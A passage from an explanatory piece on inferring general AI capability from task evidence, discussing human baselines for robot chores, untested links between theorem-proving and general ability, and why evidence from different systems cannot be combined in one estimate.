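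The assumption about the chore can also greatly change the result, but testers can do more to check it by having a person operate the same robot. The more often the person succeeds, the less often a generally capable system that has practised with the robot should fail.

No experiment has tested whether the ability to prove hard theorems predicts general ability. Researchers would need to test many systems that can prove such theorems on a wide range of other tasks, and count how many are not generally capable. They would also need to count how many systems that can't prove such theorems are generally capable and how many are not. Researchers have begun this work with language-model benchmarks that require typed answers. On these, performance in mathematics correlates closely with performance on other tasks, but the benchmarks don't cover physical tasks such as making a bed or cleaning a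 kitchen.

The calculation also assumes that the same system attempted both tasks. If Claude proves the theorem and a robot running Helix 2.5 fails to make the bed, the estimate for Claude stays at 43%.
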